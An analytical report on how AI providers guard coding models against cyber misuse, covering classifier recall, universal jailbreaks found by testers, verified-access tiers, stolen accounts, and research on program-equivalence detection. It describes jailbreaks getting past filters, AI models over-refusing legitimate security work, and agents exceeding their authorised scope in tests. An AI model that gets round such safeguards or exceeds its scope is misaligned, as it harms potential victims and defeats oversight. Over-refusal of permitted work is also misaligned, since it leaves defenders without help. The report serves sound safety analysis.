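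A persistent user could still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, a hundred blocked requests would probably attract attention, and Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. *Redeploying Fable 5* also says that Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted at the time that the models' return left questions about future jailbreaks open.

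### OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI screens every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it is, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policy, determines which kind of threat the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Only the second stage judges purpose, so a request may escape that judgment if the first stage fails to recognise its topic. OpenAI partly guards against this by running more than one kind of first-stage classifier and passing on anything that any of them flags.

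OpenAI reports that the version of this system that protects GPT-5.6, the family of models before GPT-6, caught 81.6% of harmful cybersecurity cases on a deliberately difficult test set, compared with 94.8% for biology. For cybersecurity, recall was 71.6% on prompts and 81.0% on the model's answers.

If those figures all describe the same conversations, checking the prompts added almost nothing to checking the answers. Two checks with the same recall but independent errors would have caught about 95%. Apparently, when the system missed a harmful answer, it nearly always missed the prompt too. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect a disguised request from the code the assistant writes. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with these figures, so it is unclear how much harmless work the system also blocked.

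OpenAI argues that imperfect recall matters less for cyberattacks than it seems to, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If errors are independent, a filter that caught only one harmful step in ten would interrupt a thirty-step attack about 96% of the time. But the argument doesn't apply to a harmful program short enough to fit in one answer, and it fails if a single jailbreak works at every step.

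The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

OpenAI ran its own search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark when blocking was switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. Like Anthropic's 99%, the 0% figure applies to one known attack.

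OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to measuring performance on unseen attacks. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In one test, OpenAI turned off the classifiers and measured how often the model itself refused a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. Automated attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, which partly explains the gap.

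Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI reports a single score for both halves, but that score implies that Astra refused at least about 83% of the unfamiliar prompts, even if it refused every familiar one. So its training did carry over to prompts from a new attacker, although both attackers were OpenAI's own and may have worked in similar ways.

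OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on a benchmark. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. The safeguards therefore seem to work much better against variants of known attacks than against new kinds of attack. The benchmark result doesn't show how many variants the filters recognised, because an attack might also fail if a jailbreak got past the filters but left the model unable to finish the exploit.

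Outside testers from four private organisations, who had more information about the safeguards' decisions than an ordinary user has, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is a considerable improvement on GPT-5.5, but four teams working for a limited time cannot rule out such a jailbreak.

A high refusal rate can also be a sign of excessive caution. GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the same cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

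In a rare outside measurement of both sides of the trade-off, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how models handle biology requests. It found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### The cost to ordinary developers

Most of the people hindered by a wide safety margin are doing nothing wrong. Complaints about Fable 5 began before the new classifier. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French trade-press article from June 2026, describes security researchers who found that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, which they believed were reacting to keywords. If they were right, the classifier was judging vocabulary more than purpose. In July, after Fable 5 returned, Antipov (2026) reported in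 *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* that it was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. The same month, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Providers try to reduce the harm from false positives. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tells the user. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has similarly sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model that is worse at cybersecurity (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). A developer whose request is harmless still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one, which makes a wide margin easier to justify. This method relies on the fallback model being too weak or too well guarded to do serious harm.

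The size of the burden is uncertain. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that Anthropic's figure at launch was fewer than 5% of sessions with fallbacks, and that the firm Artificial Analysis found 2% in benchmark tests. Both figures predate the new classifier, and neither separates false positives from correct blocks. If misuse is rare, nearly all of the blocks were false positives.

Mistaken blocks are more disruptive when they affect agents, because they can interrupt hours of work. OpenAI warns in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks whether the agent is exceeding its instructions, though users may not care which monitor made the mistake.

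Anthropic has since reduced its false positives. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology. The 55% fall in blocked requests that Pogorelec reported for Fable 5.2 suggests progress on the newer model too. But blocks can fall either because a classifier has become better at judging purpose or because the provider has made it more lenient. To tell which, an outsider would need recall and false-positive rates from the same test, including rewrites that were not in the classifier's training data.

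## The view that control should rest on who is asking

Suppose a provider has a classifier that passes such a test perfectly. Two people send the provider identical requests for a program that checks whether a known flaw lets an outsider into a company's server. One of them has a contract with the company and the other does not. A classifier that reads only the request and the answer has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

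Legitimate requests differ from criminal ones in authorisation, meaning the agreement of the system's owner, which can't be found by reading the code more closely. OpenAI's policy includes authorisation in its definition of misuse, banning dual-use work that a user does with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. Both legitimate users and criminals can write that they have permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone who wants to patch the code or someone who wants to attack a system that runs it.

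The argument is convincing for dual-use work. It matters less for ransomware, since no victim agrees to extortion and a provider can block it for everyone. Knowing who is asking also doesn't show whether they have permission. A passport proves a person's name but not that a hospital has hired them to test its network, and a qualified tester can still attack a system illegally. Identity is a useful stand-in for authorisation because vetted professionals are less likely than strangers to be criminals, and because the provider knows whom to ban if one of them is.

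*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) called the general policy "differential access" and distinguished promoting access, managing it and denying it by default. Anthropic adopted a strict version in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model widely.

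### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme for a wider group of security professionals at first had one level of access. Approved users could get blocks lifted on high-risk dual-use work but not on prohibited work, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* in July 2026. On October 6, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, which also cover the stronger Mythos models.

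| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
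| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals have to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does red-team work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

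An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government, and the organisation must show that it has authority to test systems of that type. These rules come closest to checking authorisation, but they apply to the organisation's work in general, so Anthropic can't use them to tell whether an approved tester has permission to test the target in a particular request.

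Anthropic normally requires all members to accept data retention. In every tier it forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which put a system out of action), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last rule applies only to people who admit their purpose. Members may still be mistakenly blocked from work that their tier permits.

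Some organisations may not qualify even if they are who they say they are. Anthropic considers whether someone could pass the capabilities on, or whether a government could compel access to them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme as a pilot on February 5, 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models. By April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI also added tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse security work less often.

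OpenAI wanted to grant access by objective criteria, and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with that of Anthropic, which was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. The two companies' programmes have since become much more alike.

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels: the default model, the same model with trusted access, and a specialised version. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request for code that demonstrates a published flaw. The default model refused, and the same model with trusted access wrote the code. Only the specialised version would also test it against a live system. The first two cases used the same prompt and model and differed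 only in the user's status.

OpenAI reorganised access in August under the name Daybreak, its line of cybersecurity products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced research and offensive testing. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out requests for advanced work such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together:

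| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused them. Verifying who is asking can therefore change little unless the provider also changes the model's training.

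By late November, OpenAI was offering Blue users fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users could get fewer refusals on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals cannot apply for Red. Once a user is approved, the safeguards are relaxed only if an administrator has enabled Daybreak and it is on for the request. OpenAI forbids members to resell access or pass it on to customers.

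The most restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5 to selected Red customers. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained it to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded the assigned task with easy targets outside the permitted scope, the model went outside that scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. OpenAI observed no violations when it added safety instructions. This training helps when an agent exceeds its instructions, but not when a user lies about which systems they may test.

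### What verification changes for rewrites

Verifying some users lets a provider be stricter with the rest. Suppose 10,000 requests to develop exploits arrive in a month, 9,900 from professionals and 100 from criminals. If the provider blocks them all, it blocks 99 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If the professionals who send 90% of the legitimate requests get verified, the provider can allow their requests and block the rest. It then blocks only 990 legitimate requests, or about ten for each harmful one. But if criminals who send five of the harmful requests also get verified, the provider lets those five through.

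The ordinary filter also becomes simpler, because it only has to detect whether code is an exploit, not whether the exploit is for a test or a crime. In the earlier notation, e can keep less of the program's behaviour, so more rewrites count as the same program. If the provider also blocks authorised testing from unverified accounts, rewording a harmful request to sound like authorised testing doesn't help it get past the filter.

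Providers already roughly follow this view. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes OpenAI's filters in similar terms. OpenAI also sets a stricter refusal boundary for high-risk accounts, so who is asking can reduce access as well as expand it.

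A stricter filter, like a wide safety margin, still misses a rewrite that looks like ordinary programming. OpenAI's completion rates don't show how often this happens, since the company doesn't report whether any of the requests were disguised. Verified users have less need to disguise their requests, so the provider depends more on approving the right people and noticing if it has approved the wrong ones.

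### Stolen and rotated accounts

Accounts with more capabilities are more attractive to thieves. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that a Discord group reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. The post is a weak source for the details, but it is clear enough that the person using an account may not be the one the provider verified.

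The companies have responded mostly by improving login security. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second login factor and makes members replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15 it will also require logins that a fake website cannot capture, and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team members already need such logins, along with company-controlled devices and background checks. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved networks. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they do less to stop employees from misusing their own access.

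Rotating accounts means opening a new one after each ban, or spreading requests over several at once. Verified accounts are hard to rotate because each needs an identity that the provider has not already banned. Ordinary accounts don't require identity checks, so a user can still rotate them, which also breaks up the history that a stateful monitor needs. A stricter default filter helps because it blocks exploit requests however new the account is, but it doesn't stop a user from requesting harmless-looking pieces of an exploit through many accounts.

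### Other providers and open-weight models

Even a verified user can split a task between providers, none of which has the others' logs, or take the whole task to the most lenient one. For example, Anthropic's access checks could not have stopped anyone from finding the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, because other companies' models could find them too.

The leading companies now have similar policies, which partly answers this objection. Riley notes that Google also put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September. Similar policies leave fewer lenient providers to choose from, but they do not combine the companies' records. If companies chose to share records, they could match verified names more easily than invented usernames, though sharing would obviously reduce users' privacy.

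Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without an account, a provider's filter or a log. OpenAI acknowledged in February that many models capable of cybersecurity work, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

Verified access can't stop this, but its supporters argue that it gives defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, describes a "defender's window" in which defenders can strengthen their systems before advanced offensive capabilities become widespread. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start but objects that independent open-source maintainers remain exposed.

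The value of the head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends. In early work with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla has since fixed many of them. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that its Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities without yet reducing cyber risk enough. These results are a reason to support the head start, but also to doubt that it will be sufficient.

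### Privacy

Members give up a good deal of privacy. They hand over identity documents and normally let the provider keep their conversations, which may describe unfixed flaws and would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic also requires, by default, that people be able to review whatever its automated checks flag.

The case for retaining records is that monitoring partly replaces blocking. A provider that relaxed its filters and kept no records would have little chance of discovering that it had trusted the wrong person. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access where it retained no data, or where customers came through another company's platform, because it could see less about who was using the model and why.

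As a compromise, Anthropic lets organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models use the programme internally without retention, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. But independent researchers who want to remain anonymous still have only the default model, and they lose more by staying anonymous as its filter gets stricter.

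### Defenders who cannot qualify

Verification works well for some small defenders. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its writer was blocked by Claude in the morning and had approval by the afternoon. But Anthropic admitted in July that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Both companies also limit individuals to the lowest tier. The 2.0% completion rate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that Daybreak Blue did little for a lone researcher whose work required exploits.

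One reply is to fund defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others. This helps people who cannot pay for access, but only if they qualify for it.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that give defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. These products run Mythos in the background and return only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic also offers open-source projects free scans and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure them.

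Users of such a product cannot give the model their own instructions, so they cannot directly ask it for a harmful program, disguised or not. The method works only for tasks that someone has built a product for. An attacker could also submit somebody else's code and use the resulting list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic intends its own scanner for code that the customer owns, so it still depends on knowing who has the right to request a scan.

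## Can software or a model tell that two programs do the same thing?

The three views disagree partly about facts that researchers can test. Many of the cleanest tests come from ordinary software engineering, where people often rewrite programs and need to know whether the new version behaves like the old one. These tests show how well software or a model can recognize equivalent programs when nobody is trying to hide the equivalence.

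### Checking one small pair

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One loops through the numbers, adding each to a total that starts at 0. The other computes n(n+1)/2. For n = 4, both return 10. For n = −3, the loop has nothing to add and returns 0, while the formula gives 3. The programs agree for every n of zero or more, so they are equivalent only if negative inputs are excluded.

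Testing means running both programs on sample inputs and comparing the results. Tests of every n from 0 to 1,000 would show no difference between the programs, and neither would a test at −1, where the formula also gives 0. A single test at −3 proves that they differ.

Real test suites miss differences too. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) examined 331 bug fixes written by an AI agent that had passed all of their projects' tests. For 94 of the fixes (28%), they found an input on which the agent's fix behaved differently from the reference fix, and confirmed the difference by running the code. This difference doesn't necessarily mean the agent's fix was wrong.

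Symbolic execution runs a program with a symbol in place of the input and records the conditions that lead down each path. If n is 0 or less, the loop never starts and the result is 0. A solver, software that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, can then look for an n of 0 or less where n(n+1)/2 is not 0. It will find one, such as −2 or −3, even if nobody thought to test negative numbers.

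Symbolic execution is less useful for positive n. The loop runs n times, so each value of n has its own path, and the number of paths is unlimited. A tool that stops after 100 rounds has not checked n = 101. Large programs can have too many paths even without loops, since thirty independent yes-or-no branches produce over a billion.

One proof can cover every n from zero upwards. It relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that the total is k(k+1)/2 after the loop has added k numbers.

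1. At the start, k and the total are both 0, so the statement is true.
2. If it is true after k numbers, the next round adds k + 1. The new total is k(k+1)/2 + (k+1), which equals (k+1)(k+2)/2. This is the same statement for k + 1.
3. When the loop finishes, k is n, so the total is n(n+1)/2.

A solver can easily check this algebra, but it needs to be given the invariant. Software can often find the invariant for a simple loop, but no method can do so for every pair of programs, because equivalence is undecidable.

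A proof also holds only if it describes the machine accurately. The algebra above assumes that numbers can be any size, but many programs store them in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. At n = 46,341, the product n(n+1) exceeds this limit. If oversized numbers wrap round to negative ones, as they do on many systems, the formula returns −1,073,716,337. The loop still returns the correct answer because it computes only the sum, which is half the product and within the limit.

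A program's interactions with outside systems are harder to describe than its arithmetic. If a program reads a website or writes to a database, a proof needs assumptions about how the website or database will behave. Effects outside the program are also easy to overlook. In one of the 94 cases, two versions of a function in the web framework Django both returned nothing, but one cleared only part of a cache. Comparing return values would have missed this difference.

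Kachroo and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to the permitted inputs, the behaviour that counts, the assumptions about the environment, and the time a program has to finish. Choosing which behaviour counts is the same as choosing e in the earlier notation.

### Four types of clone

Software engineers call duplicated code a clone, and usually distinguish four types.

| Type | What may differ | Example based on the summing loop |
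|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | The same loop with a comment added |
| 2 | Also names, fixed values and data types | The same loop with "total" renamed "s" |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or changed statements | The loop with an extra line that returns 0 at once if n is 0 |
| 4 | All of the code, as long as it does the same job | The formula, for n of zero or more |

A tool can find Type 1 clones by comparing text after removing comments and spacing. For Type 2, it also replaces names and values with placeholders. For Type 3, it measures how much the code overlaps and applies a threshold. Type 4 clones may have no text in common, so a detector has to run the code, analyze its logic, or learn from examples what similar code does.

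Similar text can be a misleading sign that two programs do the same thing. Changing the loop's starting value from 1 to 2 produces a Type 2 clone that returns the wrong sum for every positive n. The formula returns the correct sum even though it looks nothing like the loop.

This causes problems in the data that researchers use to train and score clone detectors. *CodeWalk* (2026) reports that most pairs labelled as clones in a sample from BigCloneBench, a widely used collection of Java clones, behaved differently when run. A high score on BigCloneBench is therefore poor evidence that a detector recognises strict equivalence. It may be better evidence that the detector recognises the looser equivalence that misuse filters need, because BigCloneBench groups code by task, such as copying a file.

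### Clones in different programming languages

In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell if programs written by different people in C++, Java and Python are equivalent. They paired solutions to 500 programming-contest problems, labelling two correct solutions to the same problem as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect one as different. Nine models judged the pairs, and OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, did best.

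| Pairs given to o4-mini | Equivalent pairs recognised | Different pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 80–84% | 83–93% |
| Two languages | 81–85% | 87–93% |

Changing the programming language made almost no difference to o4-mini's performance. This suggests that translation alone doesn't hide what a program does from a capable model, which is encouraging for filters. Several small models did much worse because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Mistral-7B judged almost every pair equivalent, so it was right about all of the equivalent cross-language pairs but only 1–2% of the non-equivalent ones.

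The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the language. On the easiest problems, o4-mini recognised 83% of equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs. On the hardest, it recognised 54% and wrongly accepted 33%. It also gave different answers across three runs on 18% of 900 pairs. It relied partly on appearance, since it was more likely to judge two programs equivalent if their code looked alike, even after Sun and colleagues adjusted for the correct answer, the difficulty and the length of the code.

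Newer models corrected some of these mistakes. Sun and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged. Both newer models judged 19 of them correctly, while all three models missed 24. When the researchers closely examined 72 apparent failures, they traced 17 to problems with the labels.

### EquiBench

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a wider range of rewrites. It contains 2,400 pairs of programs in Python, C, CUDA (a language for graphics processors) and x86-64 assembly (the low-level instructions that most PCs run). Half of the pairs in each category are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%.

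| Category | Source of the equivalent pairs | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, renaming | A tool that renames variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python, algorithms | Two accepted solutions to a contest problem | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Python, both | Two accepted solutions, with variables renamed | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Assembly | A tool that searches for faster code and proves it equivalent | 65.8% | 84.5% |
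| CUDA | A compiler that organises the same calculation differently | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| C | A compiler that removes code with no effect | 47.9% | 68.8% |

The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0%. Giving models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step barely helped. The November 2025 version of *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 models, and the best scores in its two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%.

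Overall accuracy can hide how often a model misses equivalent programs, the most important error when detecting rewrites. On the CUDA pairs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the different programs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones (its recall). The compiler had rearranged the code so heavily that equivalent programs looked unrelated.

Newer scores on the Python pairs are higher, but many of the algorithm labels are wrong, which makes the algorithm score unreliable. Sun and colleagues report that o4-mini scored 91% on renaming and 82% on algorithms. Kachroo and colleagues checked all 1,200 Python pairs with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent proposes inputs that might expose a difference, and separate copies of the model each predict what one program will do without seeing the other program. Fixed rules then compare the predictions. The agent failed to confirm the published label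 on 230 pairs, and running the code proved the label wrong in 216 of them.

The mistakes arose because EquiBench treats two contest solutions as equivalent if the contest accepted both, and the contests' tests missed some differences. For example, two programs add up the digits after the decimal point in a fraction. One does exact long division, while the other first converts the fraction to a rounded decimal. For the first 16 decimal places of 10/3, the exact program returns 48 and the rounding one returns 50.

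The method could confirm a labelling error only in a pair labelled equivalent, by finding an input on which the two programs behaved differently. It did so for 111 of the 200 pairs labelled equivalent in the algorithms category. A perfect judge would therefore agree with at most 289 of the 400 labels in that category, or 72%.

o4-mini's 82% is higher than a perfect judge could score. To get it, the model must have accepted roughly 40 or more pairs that are not equivalent. It probably made the same mistake as the contests, noticing that both programs solve the problem and overlooking rare inputs. These scores are thus a poor measure of strict equivalence, but they may be a fair measure of whether a model recognises a shared purpose.

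EquiBench also gives models a description of the contest problem with each Python pair, which makes a shared purpose easier to recognise. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) presents a similar benchmark that omits the description to test reasoning about the code alone.

Other recent tests suggest that newer models are good at some versions of this task. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly classified 225 of 226 bugs involving refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). The test set consisted of bugs, so this result is little evidence of how often the model would raise false alarms on correct code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted programs into groups that it judged equivalent. In 93% to 97% of the groups, the programs gave matching results when researchers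 ran them. That is good precision, but it doesn't show how many equivalent programs the model put in separate groups.

### Unfamiliar programs

A detector may do well on familiar functions and badly on new ones. The contest problems are public, so many of them may be in models' training data. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) trained a model to judge pairs of Haskell programs, then tested it on EquiBench. The model improved considerably on Python pairs with renamed variables or different algorithms, which required reasoning similar to that for the Haskell pairs. It improved little or not at all on low-level code in C, CUDA and assembly, which required a different kind of reasoning.

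*OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) used code that was unlikely to resemble a model's training data. It contains 200 pairs of programs, and the two programs in each pair compute the same sequence of whole numbers, just as the summing programs both produce 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote one program in each pair, and an automated search had found the other. Six models then had to prove the two programs equivalent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

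DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of the pairs equivalent, though it had written half of the programs. No other model proved more than three. Standard automatic proof methods, which need only one line of Lean, proved 21, and the models failed on 13 of those.

The result is striking, but the models could not run Lean to find and correct their mistakes, and Lin and Chen did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model that failed to write a valid proof might still have given the correct verdict.

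### Correct verdicts with different proofs

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, directly compared verdicts with proofs and included stronger models. They designed two small programming languages. One uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations such as addition. The other also reverses conditions, so a loop keeps running while its condition is false. Each language had 100 pairs of equivalent programs.

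The models first gave a verdict and explained it in ordinary language. Separately, they wrote a proof in a format that software could check. In this format, a model matches up parts of the two programs and states how their variables relate before and after each part. The summing loop's invariant is a claim of this kind. A solver called cvc5 checks any claims the model leaves unproved.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Valid proofs on the first attempt |
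|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B gave almost equally good verdicts, but Sol produced more than twice as many valid proofs. Some failures were only formatting errors, which affected 58 of Opus 5.5's 200 first attempts. When the models could revise their work using error reports from the checking software, Opus's success rate rose to 97.5%, and the rate for all five models together rose from 56% to 80%.

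On the 146 tasks where Sol and Luna both ended up with valid proofs, Sol left claims covering about 7% of the programs' statements for the solver to check, while Luna left claims covering 77%. The solver checks loops for only a limited number of rounds, so claims a model leaves to it may get a weaker check than claims the model proves.

A model can also reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. Opus correctly judged that two programs for drawing a fractal were equivalent, but in its explanation it wrongly assumed that x and y had the same values in both programs at the start of each round of the outer loop. In a sample run, x was 0 in one program and 5 in the other at the start of the second round.

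Wang and colleagues then had each model judge individual claims from its own proofs. The models agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time, but they accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted. So a provider that let a model check its own reasoning would miss some errors that a separate tool could catch.

Every pair of programs in the study was equivalent, so always answering "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The verdict scores therefore don't show whether the models can distinguish equivalent programs from different ones.

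### A filter usually has only one program

All of these tests supply two complete programs. A misuse filter usually has one request, often in ordinary English, and no reference program. Even after the assistant answers, the filter has only one program, which may depend on files the filter hasn't read.

If a user supplies code and asks for a rewrite, the filter has two programs to compare, but checking that they match wouldn't show whether the original was harmful.

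A provider could instead compare each answer with a library of known harmful programs, but false positives would add up. Suppose the library holds 1,000 programs and the checker wrongly matches a harmless program in one comparison out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, about 63% of harmless programs will match at least one entry. Keeping that figure near 1% would require an error rate of one in 100,000 comparisons. Real errors would not be independent, and most harmless programs would be easier to tell apart from the library than a correct contest solution is from an incorrect one. The error rate would still have to be extremely low.

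Careful comparison also takes a lot of computation. The three general-purpose models that Lin and Chen tested typically produced between 61,000 and 114,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for each pair of programs. That is too much for a provider to run for every message, let alone for every entry in a library.

The filter's task is easier than these tests in one respect. It needs only the looser notion of sameness, so it can tolerate many of the mistakes that lower a model's score on strict equivalence, such as overlooking one rare input.

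Evidence about single programs is more relevant to whether classifiers can judge what code is for. Wang and colleagues also gave each model the rules of the two languages and asked it to predict what both programs in a pair would output for a given input. The models got both outputs right in 858 of 1,000 cases. A classifier with this ability could work out some of what a program does without running it or comparing it with another. But the researchers supplied the input, and a classifier reading an unfamiliar program would have to work out which inputs to consider itself.

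## What grouping malware into families shows about recognising variants

Antivirus companies had to recognise rewritten programs decades before language models could write them. Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, often automatically. *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2010) cites roughly 30,000 distinct variants of the Bagle worm from two months of 2007. A human analyst needs about ten hours on average to analyse one unfamiliar sample fully (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021, *MOTIF*). At that rate, analysing every Bagle variant separately would have taken about 150 years of full-time work.

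Defenders sort malware into families, groups of malicious programs that share ancestry or behaviour. Once an analyst understands one member of a family, a new variant needs much less attention, and one removal procedure may work for the whole family.

### Bytes, structure and behaviour

The simplest way to group samples is by their bytes. A fingerprint of a whole file matches only exact copies, so defenders also use looser fingerprints that cover part of the file, such as the list of outside functions it uses.

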